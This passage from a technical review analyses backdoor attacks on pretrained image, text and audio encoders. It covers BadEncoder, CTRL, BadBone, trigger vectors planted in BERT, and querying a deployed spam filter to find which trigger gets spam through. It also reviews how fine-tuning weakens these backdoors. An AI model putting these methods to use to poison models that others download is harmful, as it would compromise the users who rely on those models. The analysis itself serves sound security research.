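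The attacker's resources made more difference. When Jia and colleagues used 10,000 food photographs as the shadow dataset, the ASR was still 98.15% on STL10 but fell to 84.80% on SVHN. The trigger also had to be large enough. For traffic signs and an encoder pretrained on CIFAR10, the attack needed the full 10 × 10 pixel square, which covers about a tenth of a 32 × 32 image, while 3 × 3 pixels were enough for house numbers. One encoder could carry several backdoors. With three triggers, each ASR was above 99% when the targets were three classes of STL10, and the ASRs ranged from 93.35% to 100% when the triggers were for three different datasets.

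### Five attacks with the same kind of head

Zhang and colleagues tested five encoder attacks in 2025, mainly to evaluate a defence called T-Core. In the runs without a defence, they put a similar three-layer head on every encoder and trained it on clean data. BadEncoder and DRUPE change the encoder's weights directly, and DRUPE is also designed to preserve the distribution of clean features. CTRL, SSLBackdoor and CorruptEncoder only add poisoned images to the pretraining data.

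| Attack | Pretraining data and user's task | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder | The six CIFAR10 and STL10 pairings above | 64.89–80.77% | 97.56–99.63% |
| DRUPE | The same six pairings | 58.43–76.39% | 80.49–98.10% |
| CTRL | CIFAR10, STL10 or GTSRB for both | 52.15–75.31% | 6.54–44.90% |
| SSLBackdoor | ImageNet, then ten ImageNet classes | 82.85% | 36.48% |
| CorruptEncoder | ImageNet, then ten ImageNet classes | 82.35% | 58.46% |

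For BadEncoder, these ASRs are within four points of the original ones on all six pairings, despite a different head and a stricter count that leaves out images already in the target class. Zhang and colleagues chose ResNet18 partly so that they could use encoders released with the earlier attacks, so this is not quite an independent replication, and some of the agreement may come from training new heads on the same weights. They also tried BadEncoder and DRUPE on a vision transformer, a different type of image network, and measured ASRs of 98.79% and 99.83%.

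The attacks that poison only the data were much weaker, even though they were tested under favourable conditions, with the user's task drawn from the pretraining dataset. Training the head doesn't change the encoder, so these backdoors must already have been weak when the encoder was released. An attacker who controls the weights can keep optimising until the encoder gives triggered images nearly the same features as the reference input, but one who controls only some of the images has to rely on someone else's pretraining to form that association, and it may form only partly.

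Zhang and colleagues list no baseline ASR beside these results, so the lowest ones are hard to interpret. A rough substitute is to spread the classifier's ordinary errors evenly over the wrong labels. For SSLBackdoor, an error rate of 17.15% over nine wrong labels gives about 1.9% each, so an ASR of 36.48% is clearly a real effect. For CTRL on STL10, the same estimate gives 5.3%, and the ASR was 9.88%. Real errors are never spread evenly, so that backdoor may have had no effect. The datasets also differ between the two groups of attacks, so the table does not give a precise ranking.

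### What the attacker assumes

All five attacks act on the features that the encoder produces at release, and those features stay the same in the experiments above. BadEncoder's loss reflects this, since L0 is defined on the encoder's output and has no term to make the backdoor withstand later changes to the weights. High ASRs under head-only training therefore show that these attacks work in the conditions they were designed for, but not whether they still work when users train part of the encoder.

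BadEncoder's results also depend on the finished classifier labelling the reference photograph correctly. When Jia and colleagues used two other photographs of trucks, which the classifier mislabelled, the attack success rates were 11.64% and 0.23%.

### A frozen network with no new head

*BADBONE* (Yang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that applies to users who train even less. In visual prompt learning, the user keeps a complete pretrained classifier, including its original output layer, and learns only a change to the input. The experiments mostly used a border 30 pixels wide around a 224 × 224 image, whose pixel values the user trains. A fixed table then translates the classifier's old labels into new ones. For example, one of the 1,000 ImageNet labels might stand for "automobile" and another for "bird". The user ignores the unassigned labels.

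The attacker doesn't know which border the user will learn, so BadBone simulates the user's training. In the first phase, the attacker freezes the network and trains a border on data similar to the user's. In the second, the attacker freezes the border and trains the network on triggered images labelled as the target class, clean images from the user's task, and ordinary ImageNet images. Yang and colleagues alternated between these phases twice. The trigger was a white square of 10 × 10 pixels, about 0.2% of the image.

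| User's task (ResNet50) | Accuracy with clean network | Accuracy with backdoored network | Baseline ASR | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | 51.58% | 91.04% | 12.44% | 98.66% |
| SVHN | 57.91% | 93.16% | 22.96% | 99.19% |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 75.68% | 95.48% | 10.68% | 96.92% |

The backdoored network is far better at the user's task than the clean one because the attacker had half of the task's original training images, with labels, and trained the network on some of them. Few attackers would have that much data. When Yang and colleagues prepared the attack with STL10 instead of CIFAR10, a smaller network (ResNet18) reached an ASR of 97.64% and an accuracy of 54.16%, compared with 54.10% for the clean network. This result is more realistic, although the two datasets share most of their classes and they reordered the labels to match. When they used photographs of faces instead,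 the ASR on CIFAR10 was still 79.26%, but accuracy fell to 11.50%, barely better than guessing among ten classes, so no user would deploy the classifier.

Without a learned border, the trigger had no visible effect. When Yang and colleagues stamped it on ImageNet test images, a backdoored ResNet18 gave the target label 0.10% of the time, as often as the clean network did. A user who tests the download before adapting it would therefore miss the backdoor even if she guessed the trigger, though she might notice that the ResNet50's ImageNet accuracy had dropped from 76.15% to about 72%. The border she learns doesn't have to match the simulated one, since a patch in a fixed position gave an attack success rate of 97.28%.

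BadBone gives evidence about frozen networks, but it doesn't test the main uncertainty of a new head, because the attacker knows in advance which output stands for the target class. The attacker publishes the output layer and recommends the table of labels. A user who trains her own head always departs from that table, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the attack may work less well when users do so.

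### How close these results come to linear probing

None of the trained heads above was clearly a linear probe. Zhang and colleagues describe their head as three linear layers, and they call the features just before its output a linear transformation of the encoder's output. Taken literally, that would make the head equivalent to a single linear layer. But they also call the head a multilayer perceptron, which normally implies nonlinear functions between the layers.

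The clearest test of a linear head is one that nobody trained. CLIP has a text encoder as well as an image encoder, and a user can build a classifier from the two without any labelled images. She writes a caption for each label, such as "A photo of a truck", and turns it into a vector t_k. The classifier picks the caption whose vector has the highest cosine similarity with the image's features. The length of φ(x) is the same for every label and can't affect the choice, so

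prediction = argmax over k of (t_k / ‖t_k‖)·φ(x)

A zero-shot classifier is a linear head with no offsets, whose weights come from the text encoder. Jia and colleagues backdoored only the image encoder and tested this classifier on three datasets. On STL10, it was 92.80% accurate, against 94.60% with the clean encoder, and the attack success rate (ASR) was 99.96%, against a baseline of 10.08%. The ASRs on GTSRB (traffic signs) and SVHN (digits) were just as high, at 99.82% and 100%, but they are weaker evidence because the classifier performed poorly on both datasets even with the clean encoder. Its accuracy was only 29.83% on GTSRB and 11.73% on SVHN, and its baseline ASR on SVHN was already 53.55%.

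The STL10 result shows that BadEncoder can reach its target without a curved decision boundary. The setup still favors the attacker more than linear probing does, because the attacker can compute the caption vectors before releasing the encoder and check that the reference input gets the right label. The attacker can't run this check on a linear layer trained on the user's private data.

A trained layer usually has offsets too, so its predictions depend on the length of the feature vector as well as its direction. BadEncoder's losses control only the direction. If a triggered image's features point the same way as the reference input's but are c times as long, the logit of label k is c·w_k·φ′(r) + b_k. The triggered image gets the reference input's label when c is close to 1, but the label with the largest offset when c is very small. The caption-based classifier has no offsets, so its high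 ASR can't show whether BadEncoder's triggered features have a suitable length for a linear layer that the user trains herself.

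## Which label does the trigger reach when the attacker does not control the head?

An attacker who publishes an encoder chooses the feature vector v that triggered inputs produce, but the head that the user trains later determines v's label. Some attackers choose a v that resembles the features of a class the user will probably have. Others plant several triggers, each with its own arbitrary vector, and hope that at least some of them reach the labels that matter.

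### Imitating one class

An imitation attack can succeed or fail depending on the reference photograph. Jia and colleagues attacked an encoder pretrained on CIFAR10, targeting the "truck" class in the STL10 dataset, and repeated the attack with three photographs of trucks from the internet.

| Reference photograph | Clean accuracy | ASR for "truck" |
|---|---|---|
| Truck 0 | 76.18% | 99.73% |
| Truck 1 | 76.10% | 11.64% |
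| Truck 2 | 75.63% | 0.23% |
| All three together | 75.33% | 99.24% |

The finished classifier labelled Truck 0 correctly and mislabelled the other two. Jia and colleagues attribute the low success rates to this.

With Truck 2, the trigger almost certainly still worked on the encoder. A trigger with no effect would give an ASR of about 10%, because about a tenth of the test images show trucks. The ASR was 0.23%, or about 18 of the 8,000 test images, so the classifier failed to recognise nearly all the real trucks when the trigger was added. The trigger had moved the features to a region that the head labelled as another class. The 11.64% for Truck 1 is harder to interpret. The trigger may have had little effect, or it may have moved the features close to a decision boundary, with about one in nine images on the truck side.

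The loss L0 suggests why the three photographs worked together. It averages the cosine similarity between a triggered image's features and those of each reference. If r0, r1 and r2 are the references' feature vectors scaled to length 1, and z is the triggered image's, the average is z·(r0 + r1 + r2)/3. This is highest when z points in the same direction as r0 + r1 + r2, so the attack aims at the average of the three photographs. For a linear head without offsets, the logits at that sum are the sums of the logits at each photograph. Some invented numbers show how one correctly labelled photograph can be enough:

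| | Logit of "truck" | Logit of "car" | Logit of "ship" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck 0 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Truck 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Truck 2 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Sum | 9 | 4 | 3 |

The head mislabels two of the photographs, but it ranks "truck" second for both and gives them different wrong labels, so "truck" still has the highest summed score by a wide margin. If Trucks 1 and 2 had each scored 0 for "truck" and 6 for "car", the sums would have been 5 for "truck" and 13 for "car", and the head would have labeled triggered images "car".

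Jia and colleagues conclude that the attack works once the classifier labels at least one reference input correctly. That was true of their three photographs, but it isn't a general rule, because it fails for the second set of numbers. The calculation is only a guide to their experiment, because their head had hidden layers and L0 can also pull the references' features towards each other.

An attacker can imitate several classes at once. Jia and colleagues planted three triggers in one encoder, each with its own reference photograph:

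| Trigger | Target class | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| White square, bottom right | Airplane | 99.73% |
| Green square, upper left | Truck | 100.00% |
| Purple square, centre | Horse | 99.86% |

Clean accuracy was 75.61%, compared with 76.14% for the clean encoder. Every trigger reached the label the attacker intended, and together the triggers covered 3 of the 10 labels. To target any of the ten classes, the attacker would need ten triggers and ten suitable references, more than this experiment tried.

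### Conflicting results for the same pair of datasets

Jia and colleagues reported an ASR of 98.51% for BadEncoder when the encoder was pretrained on STL10 and the user classified CIFAR10 images. Sha, He and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks*, ran the same attack on the same datasets and measured an ASR of 0.2% when they trained only the head. They concluded that BadEncoder is "not stable in all datasets". Their paper mainly studied training the whole model, which removed the backdoor.

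The two set-ups were similar, and Sha and colleagues used the code that came with BadEncoder.

| | Jia and colleagues | Sha and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder | ResNet18 | ResNet18 |
| Pretraining | SimCLR, 1,000 epochs, learning rate 0.001 | SimCLR, 1,000 epochs, learning rate 0.0003 |
| Head | Two hidden layers | Multilayer, size not given |
| Head training | 500 epochs, learning rate 0.0001 | 200 epochs, learning rate 0.0003 |
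| Target class in CIFAR10 | Airplane | Not given in the training details |
| ASR, CIFAR10 encoder and STL10 task | 99.73% | 99.8% |
| ASR, STL10 encoder and CIFAR10 task | 98.51% | 0.2% |

The differences in head training probably don't explain the gap. Jia and colleagues found that BadEncoder's ASR stayed high when they changed settings such as the learning rate and the number of epochs. Sha and colleagues also reproduced the attack almost exactly with the two datasets swapped, so their code worked in at least one direction.

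An ASR of 0.2% is again too low for a trigger that does nothing, which would give about 10% over all the test images. If the count leaves out images that already show the target class, ordinary mistakes alone would give about 1.5%, assuming the clean accuracy of 86.77% that Jia and colleagues measured and errors spread evenly over the nine wrong labels. The trigger therefore probably moved the features, and the head assigned them a label other than the target.

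A misclassified reference input would produce this pattern, and the figure is very close to the 0.23% for Truck 2. Sha and colleagues don't report which label their head gave the reference photograph, so this explanation is unconfirmed. Counting the wrong class as the target during evaluation would also give a result near zero. Preprocessing could also matter, because Sha and colleagues list STL10 images at 96 × 96 pixels, while Jia and colleagues shrank them to 32 × 32, and the same trigger covers a much smaller share of a larger image.

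The tests by Zhang and colleagues described above included this pairing and support the high figure, but they may have reused the original attack's encoders. BadEncoder can clearly work with an STL10 encoder and a CIFAR10 task, but an attacker who runs the code once can't assume that the attack has worked.

### Using more references and a trained trigger

Wang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Model Supply Chain Poisoning*, designed an attack called TransTroj that depends less on a single photograph. The attacker collects up to ten reference images of the target class and first trains the trigger while leaving the clean encoder F unchanged. The trigger t maximises the average over shadow images x and reference images r of

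s(F(x ⊕ t), F(r))

where s is a similarity measure such as cosine similarity. The attacker then trains the encoder to bring the features even closer together. The result is a trigger that already resembles the target class to an encoder with no backdoor. A white square in a corner has no such resemblance, so BadEncoder has to create the whole association by changing the encoder's weights.

Using several references should help for the same reason as in the truck experiment. A single photograph may be unusual for its class, while the average of ten is more likely to fall where the head was trained on many examples of that class. Wang and colleagues plotted the features of CIFAR10 images from a ResNet18 and found that dog photographs from the internet fell in the same region as CIFAR10's dogs. They report an ASR of nearly 100% on most of six downstream tasks. In their experiments, users trained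 the whole encoder together with a linear head, so these results are not from a frozen encoder.

Wang and colleagues call the attack task-agnostic, but they only require triggered inputs to receive the target label when the user's task includes the target class. If the target class is dogs, the attacker doesn't need to know which animal dataset the user has, but the dataset must include dogs.

### Fixed vectors for an unknown task

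An attacker can also plant a backdoor without choosing a class. Shen, Ji and colleagues did this with BERT, a pretrained text encoder, in *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All* (2021). BERT adds a special token to the start of every text, and most users take that token's output, a vector of 768 numbers, as the feature vector for the whole text. The attack trains BERT to output a predefined vector V for this token whenever the text contains the trigger, which can be a rare word or a meaningless string such as "cf".

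The attacker trains one copy of the clean encoder and keeps another frozen as a reference. For ordinary text, the loss is the squared difference between the two copies' outputs, which keeps the backdoored encoder useful. For text with a trigger, the loss pulls the special token's output towards V and keeps the outputs for all other tokens close to the reference copy's. The user's head then receives roughly the same input for every text containing that trigger, so it gives them all the same label.

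The attacker can't know this label in advance, so Shen and colleagues plant several triggers with different vectors to reach more labels. Some of these vectors are opposites, V and −V.

The reason for using opposites is clearest with two labels. Let u be the difference between the two labels' weight vectors and c the difference between their offsets. The head chooses label 1 if u·V + c is positive and label 0 if it is negative. To reach the other label for certain, the attacker would need a vector V′ with

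u·V′ + c = −(u·V + c)

Solving this requires u and c, which the attacker doesn't have. The vector −V gives −u·V + c, which differs from the ideal value by 2c. This is close enough if the head's offsets are small.

| u·V | c | Logit difference at V | Logit difference at −V | Labels reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | Both |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 | Only label 1 |

The pair reaches both labels exactly when |u·V| is larger than |c|. V and −V lie at equal distances on either side of the origin, and they get different labels if the decision boundary passes between them. A large offset can move the boundary so far from the origin that both vectors end up on the same side. This might happen when one label is much more common than the other in the user's data. Making V longer helps the attacker, since doubling V doubles u·V and leaves c unchanged.

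With more than two labels and no offsets, switching from V to −V reverses the order of all the logits. The label that scored highest at V scores lowest at −V, so the pair reaches two different labels unless all the scores are equal. The attacker needs vectors in other directions to reach the remaining labels. These calculations assume a linear head, but Shen and colleagues describe their head as a small neural network, for which the symmetry is only approximate.

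### How many labels the vectors reach

Shen and colleagues compared two ways of arranging the vectors, in which every entry is 1 or −1:

- **POR-1** splits the 768 entries into eight blocks of 96. The vector for the first trigger is −1 everywhere. Each later trigger changes one more block to 1, until the ninth vector is 1 everywhere.
- **POR-2** splits the entries into three blocks of 256 and uses all eight combinations of signs, such as (1, 1, −1) and (−1, 1, −1).

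POR-2 consists of four pairs of opposite vectors, while in POR-1 only the first and last vectors are opposite. Neighbouring POR-1 vectors agree on seven of their eight blocks, so their cosine similarity is 0.75. No two POR-2 vectors have a similarity above one third. A head is therefore more likely to give neighbouring POR-1 vectors the same label.

The experiments measured label coverage on three text datasets, averaged over ten runs. For comparison, if each trigger hit one of K equally likely labels at random, T triggers would on average cover a share 1 − (1 − 1/K)^T of the labels.

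| Task | Labels | POR-1 coverage | Random hits, same number of triggers | POR-2 coverage | Random hits, same number of triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGNews | 4 | 75% | 92.5% | 95% | 90.0% |
| Subjects | 4 | 77.5% | 92.5% | 90% | 90.0% |
| YouTube | 9 | 45.6% | 65.4% | 67.8% | 61.0% |
| YouTube, about twice the triggers | 9 | 58% | 86.5% | 82% | 84.8% |

POR-1 had nine triggers in the first three rows and 17 in the last, and POR-2 had eight and 16. POR-2 covered more labels than POR-1 on every task, but only about as many as random hits would. POR-1 covered far fewer than that, which is consistent with the similarity between neighbouring vectors. The calculation somewhat overestimates how many labels random hits would cover, because real labels take up unequal parts of the feature space and small ones are easy to miss.

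Shen and colleagues interpret the POR-2 result on AGNews as meaning that an attacker can target any label. This is nearly right for AGNews's four labels, since 95% coverage over ten runs means that the triggers missed a label only twice in 40 chances. On YouTube, which has nine labels, eight triggers could not have covered them all, and they reached about six on average. Sixteen triggers reached about seven.

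All these users fine-tuned the whole encoder along with the head, which can move the predefined vectors as well as the boundaries. The same triggers might therefore reach more or fewer labels if the encoder were frozen.

### Training the vectors to spread out

*UOR*, by Du, Li and colleagues, replaces the hand-picked vectors with ones that the attacker trains. In Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *UOR*, the authors' argument is that fixed patterns of 1 and −1 may cover the feature space unevenly and may suit one encoder better than another. They treat clean text and the text for each of n triggers as n + 1 groups. For a text i and another text p from the same group, the loss is

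−log [exp(z_i·z_p/τ) / Σ_a exp(z_i·z_a/τ)]

Here z is a text's output vector, the sum covers all texts other than i, and τ is a constant that the attacker sets to 0.5. The loss is low when texts in the same group have similar vectors and texts in different groups don't. Training therefore clusters texts with the same trigger and pushes the clusters apart. A second loss keeps the vectors for clean text where the original encoder put them.

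The attacker also searches the 5,000 rarest words in the encoder's vocabulary for trigger words that make this easier. The attacker does this before training the encoder, because changing a trigger word afterwards would undo the backdoor for the old word. Du and colleagues report better results than with hand-picked vectors on several text classification tasks, again mostly after full fine-tuning.

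Spreading the clusters evenly doesn't guarantee that they cover every label, because the loss pushes them away from clean text as well as from each other, while the user's boundaries depend only on where her clean examples lie. By contrast, an attacker who imitates a class places triggered inputs among those examples.

Du and colleagues also introduced measures that separate two questions: how consistently a trigger leads to one label, and how many labels the triggers reach together. Suppose a task has four labels, and the attacker's four triggers behave as follows:

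| Trigger | Label it reaches most often | Share of triggered texts with that label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 99% |
| 2 | A | 95% |
| 3 | B | 80% |
| 4 | C | 97% |

The average is 92.75% over triggers but only 69% over labels, using the best trigger for each label and zero for D. Label coverage is 75% if a trigger can reach the label at any rate, but only 50% if it must do so at least 90% of the time, the threshold that Du and colleagues used.

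The average over triggers has another weakness. It defines each trigger's target as the label that the trigger turns out to reach most often. On a balanced task with two labels, a trigger with no effect would score about 50%, because the classifier already gives each label to about half of the texts.

### Learning the label from the deployed classifier

An attacker who plants several triggers can learn which label each one produces by querying the user's classifier once it is in service. Shen and colleagues give the example of an email provider that builds a spam filter on a backdoored encoder and offers it as an online service. The attacker submits texts containing each trigger, notes which trigger makes the filter output "not spam", and adds that trigger to real spam. The attacker only needs to be able to submit texts and see the labels, and does not need access to the head's weights or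 the training data.

Shen and colleagues identify a trigger's label by submitting the trigger on its own. Du and colleagues found that this can mislead, because the trigger alone sometimes produces features in a different region from a text that contains it. They instead insert the trigger into many texts from the user's validation set and take the most frequent label. A real attacker wouldn't have that validation set but could write similar texts. With eight triggers and 20 texts for each, this takes 160 queries.

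This way, the attacker can discover which label each trigger reaches but can't change it. If no trigger reaches "not spam", the attacker can't add one to an encoder that the user has already downloaded. If the user retrains the head, the triggers may reach different labels, so the attacker would have to check them again.

Querying is also useful for imitation attacks. BadEncoder's attacker could submit one triggered photograph to learn whether the user's classifier labels it a truck, and try another trigger if it doesn't.

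### When the user has no such class

If the user's task has no class for trucks, an attack that imitates trucks can't reach its target. The triggered images still have features like those of a truck, and the head has to give them one of its own labels. In a task with buses, bicycles and pedestrians, that label would probably be "bus". In a task with tissue images or house numbers, the label would be hard to predict.

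Even in a task the attacker didn't target, the backdoor can do damage by sending triggered images to one label regardless of what they show, but the published tests reveal little about how often this happens. For these tasks, Jia and colleagues report clean accuracy, which shows that the encoder remains useful, but no results for triggered images.

Predefined vectors don't belong to any class, so a missing class doesn't cause the same problem, but there may be a label that none of the vectors reaches. In Wang and colleagues' plot of CIFAR10 image features, none of the vectors from NeuBA fell in the region for dogs. The plot reduces the features to two dimensions, so it can't show the head's boundaries exactly, but it illustrates why several arbitrary vectors may all miss one class.

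### Targeted and untargeted success

When a classifier has only two labels, as the spam filter does, each input has only one wrong label. An untargeted attack, which needs only a wrong label, therefore has the same goal as a targeted one on any input the classifier would otherwise label correctly. With more labels, targeted and untargeted success can differ widely.

*Exploring the Universal Vulnerability of Prompt-based Learning Paradigm* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack on classifiers that turn a task into filling in a missing word, such as "It was a ___ movie", instead of adding a new head. The attacker plants six triggers, each with its own fixed vector for the missing word, and makes every pair of vectors either orthogonal or opposite so that the triggers reach more labels.

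Xu and colleagues count an attack on a correctly classified text as successful if at least one of the six triggers changes the prediction. The ASR was between 98.1% and 99.9% on five tasks with two labels, and 100% on AG, a news dataset with four. Triggers that reach only two of AG's labels can produce this 100%, so it doesn't show that the attacker has complete control over the classifier. Suppose one trigger turns every text into "sports" and another turns every text into "business". The "business" trigger changes the prediction for all the sports stories, and the "sports" trigger changes it for everything else. Untargeted success is then 100%, but label coverage is only 50% because the attacker can't make any text come out as "world news" or "science".

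Even one trigger can score high on the untargeted measure. If it makes the classifier label every text "sports" and the four topics are equally common, it changes 75% of correct predictions. With nine equally common labels, it changes 89%. Adding labels makes untargeted attacks look stronger, but it makes targeted attacks with arbitrary vectors harder.

An experiment by Shen and colleagues comes close to this extreme. They planted two triggers and tested them on named entity recognition, where the classifier labels each word in a text as part of a name (of a person or place, for instance) or as an ordinary word. Accuracy on words that belonged to names fell from 98.47% to 0% with one trigger and to 0.05% with the other. This is almost perfect for an untargeted attack on names. But both triggers mainly caused these words to be labelled as ordinary, so the attacker couldn't use them to make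 the classifier label a person as a place. Ordinary words are far more common than names in most texts, so the head's offset may have favoured that label, as in the binary example where V and −V end up on the same side of the boundary.

An untargeted attack suits some tasks better than a targeted one. A speech recogniser, for example, returns a transcript instead of choosing from a short list of labels, so a single target class would make little sense. *Backdooring Acoustic Foundation Models for Physically Realizable Triggers* (2026) describes an attack on audio encoders in which the attacker doesn't know the user's task and tries only to make the downstream model perform badly. On SUPERB, a collection of speech tasks, the models worked almost normally on clean recordings, but the trigger lowered performance on every task. Speech recognition and phoneme recognition (identifying the individual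 sounds of speech) fell to roughly the level of random guessing.

### Different heads on the same encoder

Two heads can have the same label coverage but assign different labels to the same trigger. In the binary example, suppose one user's head has u·V = 3 and another's has u·V = −3, both with c = 0.5. The logit differences at V and −V are 3.5 and −2.5 for the first user, and −2.5 and 3.5 for the second. Both heads have full coverage, but the triggers' labels are swapped, so an attacker who learned the labels from one classifier would choose the wrong trigger for the other.

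The published averages can't show how often this happens. Shen and colleagues repeated both the backdoor training and the user's fine-tuning ten times, so their coverage figures combine differences between encoders with differences between heads. Du and colleagues ran each experiment five times, but they determined each trigger's target from the finished classifier, so a trigger that led to "sports" in one run and "business" in the next would count as a success both times. To isolate the effect of the head's random initialization, an experimenter would have to keep one backdoored encoder frozen, train many heads on the same clean data, and record the label each trigger reached. None of the experiments with predefined vectors described here did this.

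## How do partial unfreezing and full fine-tuning compare in vision?

Training the encoder's weights usually weakens a backdoor, though the effect varies widely. In the most direct comparison, one epoch of full fine-tuning cut BadEncoder's ASR from 99.8% to 12.7%. In one test of the CTRL backdoor, ASR fell by only about two percentage points. A recent attack is designed to become active only once the user fine-tunes.

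### How clean images can change the trigger's features

The user's images contain no trigger, so her training doesn't directly reward or penalise the encoder's response to one. It can still change that response, because triggered and clean images pass through the same weights. If a training step on clean images changes the encoder's weights by Δ, a triggered image's features move, to a first approximation, by J·Δ, where J is the matrix of derivatives of those features with respect to the weights. The features stay roughly where they were if clean training changes only weights they hardly depend on, but they can move a long way if both kinds of image rely on the same weights.

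Fine-tuning can break a backdoor pathway by changing the inputs to a neuron whose own weights stay the same. Suppose a neuron receives two numbers, a₁ and a₂, from the layer before it and outputs max(0, 2a₁ − a₂ − 2). A typical clean image gives (0.5, 0.5), so the neuron outputs 0, and a triggered image gives (3, 1), so it outputs 3. If the neuron is inactive on every clean image, its gradient is always zero, and clean training doesn't change its incoming or outgoing weights, apart from weight decay. Clean training can still change the earlier layers, because the filters that respond to a white square also respond to edges in ordinary digits. If a triggered image now gives (1.5, 1), the neuron outputs 0 and no longer responds to the trigger.

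An imitation attack can also fail when the triggered features don't change. Full fine-tuning moves the features of the target class's clean images to wherever the classes are easiest to separate, and the triggered features move with them only if they depend on the same weights. If the target class is trucks, for example, and only the clean truck features move, the head may assign their old region, where the triggered features remain, to another class.

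### When clean training is certain to remove a backdoor

Li, Bhagoji and colleagues (2023), in *On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models*, proved that enough clean training removes a backdoor under certain conditions. In their analysis, the attacker trains a classifier on the loss α·L_p + (1 − α)·L_0, where L_0 is the ordinary loss on clean data, L_p is the loss for giving triggered images the target label, and α is the share of poisoned data. Let θ_mix be the weights that minimise this mixture and θ* the weights that minimise L_0 alone. If both losses are strongly convex, meaning that they curve upwards by at least σ_p and σ_0 in every direction, then

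‖θ_mix − θ*‖ ≤ α·‖∇L_p(θ*)‖ / (α·σ_p + (1 − α)·σ_0)

Poisoning can therefore push the weights only a limited distance, and gradient descent on clean data brings them back. The number of steps needed to get within ε of θ* is

α·γ_p / (ε·(α·σ_p + (1 − α)·σ_0))

where γ_p limits how quickly the gradient of L_p can change. If the two curvatures are equal, doubling the share of poisoned data doubles the number of steps.

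Strong convexity excludes the main difficulty, which is that clean data may not determine all the weights. A strongly convex clean loss has exactly one minimum, but a deep network can usually fit the same clean images with many different sets of weights, some with a working backdoor and some without, and training can stop at any of them. Along a direction in weight space that clean images don't use, the loss is flat and σ_0 is zero, so the theorem doesn't apply. The proof also assumes that the clean data come from the original distribution, whereas a user who adapts an encoder normally has a different task.

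Li and colleagues then tested real networks, using a nine-layer ResNet on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR10. They poisoned 10% of the initial training data, then updated the classifier 15 times on clean images, with five epochs of full fine-tuning per update. At each update, they rotated the digits a further 4 degrees and shifted the hue of the CIFAR10 images slightly further. They measured the backdoor's survival as the number of updates after the initial training for which the ASR stayed above 50%.

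All three attacks tested faded gradually, and they faded faster under larger drifts. More visible triggers lasted longer. Contrary to the theorem, adding more poisoned data beyond a certain share made the backdoor disappear sooner. Raising the learning rate from 0.005 to 0.5 kept the backdoor from surviving even one update, but it also lowered accuracy after all 15 updates from 99% to 91% on MNIST and from 92% to 60% on CIFAR10. Training for 20 epochs per update instead of five had much less effect.

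These classifiers kept their original labels and output layer, so a backdoor could survive in that layer as well as in the features. A backdoor can survive only in the features if the user replaces the output layer.

### BadEncoder after one epoch

When Sha and colleagues adapted their backdoored CIFAR10 encoder to STL10, the ASR was 99.8% after training only the head but 12.7% after one epoch of full fine-tuning. Jia and colleagues reported a baseline of 10.38% for STL10, so full fine-tuning removed almost all of the attack's effect.

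That epoch took about 0.004 GPU hours, or roughly 15 seconds. The standard STL10 training set has 5,000 labelled images, so one epoch would be 20 weight updates if Sha and colleagues fine-tuned with the batch size of 256 they used for pretraining. (They list 50,000 images, which would make it about 200 updates.) The optimiser may help explain why so little training was enough. They pretrained with Adam and probably fine-tuned with it too. Adam rescales each weight's gradient, so weights that are barely used on clean images can change as much early on as heavily used ones.

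Sha and colleagues also tested an encoder pretrained on STL10, as well as two other downstream tasks, CIFAR10 and SVHN. They report that full fine-tuning always removed the backdoor within an epoch. The result for the STL10 encoder on CIFAR10 doesn't show whether full fine-tuning removes a backdoor, because the ASR was already 0.2% with head-only training.

Sha and colleagues' second set of experiments started from complete classifiers. They trained a backdoored classifier on CIFAR100, which has 100 classes of everyday objects and animals, then replaced its output layer and fine-tuned every weight on CIFAR10. The attacker can't choose the label here, so they measured the ASR as the share of triggered images assigned to one particular class. With the BadNets attack, it was 37.8% after one epoch and stayed around 20% from the twentieth epoch on. An inactive trigger would give about 10% with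 ten equally common classes, or slightly more if they picked the class after seeing the predictions, so about half of the remaining 20% may have nothing to do with the backdoor. They don't report the ASR with a frozen encoder for this case, so it is unclear how much of the backdoor's effect fine-tuning removed.

Full fine-tuning on the original task can leave a backdoor almost intact. Sha and colleagues fine-tuned a backdoored CIFAR10 classifier on CIFAR10. After 100 epochs, the Blended attack, whose trigger is a faint overlay on the whole image, still had an ASR of 97.8%. The classifier already fitted the CIFAR10 images, so they probably produced only small gradients, and its output layer still linked the trigger to the target class.

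### CTRL, a backdoor that mostly survived

*An Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor Attack on Self-supervised Learning* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2022) introduces CTRL, an attack that poisons only the pretraining data. The attacker adds a trigger to images of the target class and inserts them into the dataset, where they make up 1% or less. The trigger strengthens certain frequencies in the image's colour channels. The resulting faint, repeating pattern covers the whole image and survives the random cropping that SimCLR applies during pretraining.

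SimCLR then builds the backdoor by itself. Li and colleagues explain this with a simplified model in which a triggered picture's features are a mixture, (1 − α)·f(x) + α·f(r), of the features of the clean picture x and of the trigger r. Here α is the trigger's share of the mixture, and all of the feature vectors f have length 1. If a plus sign marks the second of the two altered copies that SimCLR pulls together, the similarity between them is

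(1 − α)²·f(x)·f(x⁺) + α²·f(r)·f(r⁺) + α(1 − α)·[f(x)·f(r⁺) + f(r)·f(x⁺)]

With α = 0.5, the first two terms add up to at most 0.5, so the total can approach 1 only if the last term supplies the other half. This requires the trigger's features to point in the same direction as those of the target class, such as trucks. The encoder therefore learns to associate the trigger with that class.

Once it has learned this, adding the trigger to an image from another class should also pull that image towards the target class. The average similarity is at least α − ε/(2(1 − α)), where ε measures how far the two copies fall short of a perfect match. For ε = 0.1, this bound is 0.04 at α = 0.1, 0.55 at α = 0.8 and −0.05 at α = 0.95, so a very strong trigger may stop working. Li and colleagues found this pattern in a trained encoder. As they strengthened the trigger, the share of a triggered image's nearest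 neighbours that came from the target class rose from zero to 100% and then fell back to zero. The ASR rose and fell in a similar way.

The researchers compared two ways of adapting a ResNet18 that they had pretrained on poisoned CIFAR10 images. The user's task also used CIFAR10, and the head had two layers. The baseline attack success rate with a clean encoder was 9.93%.

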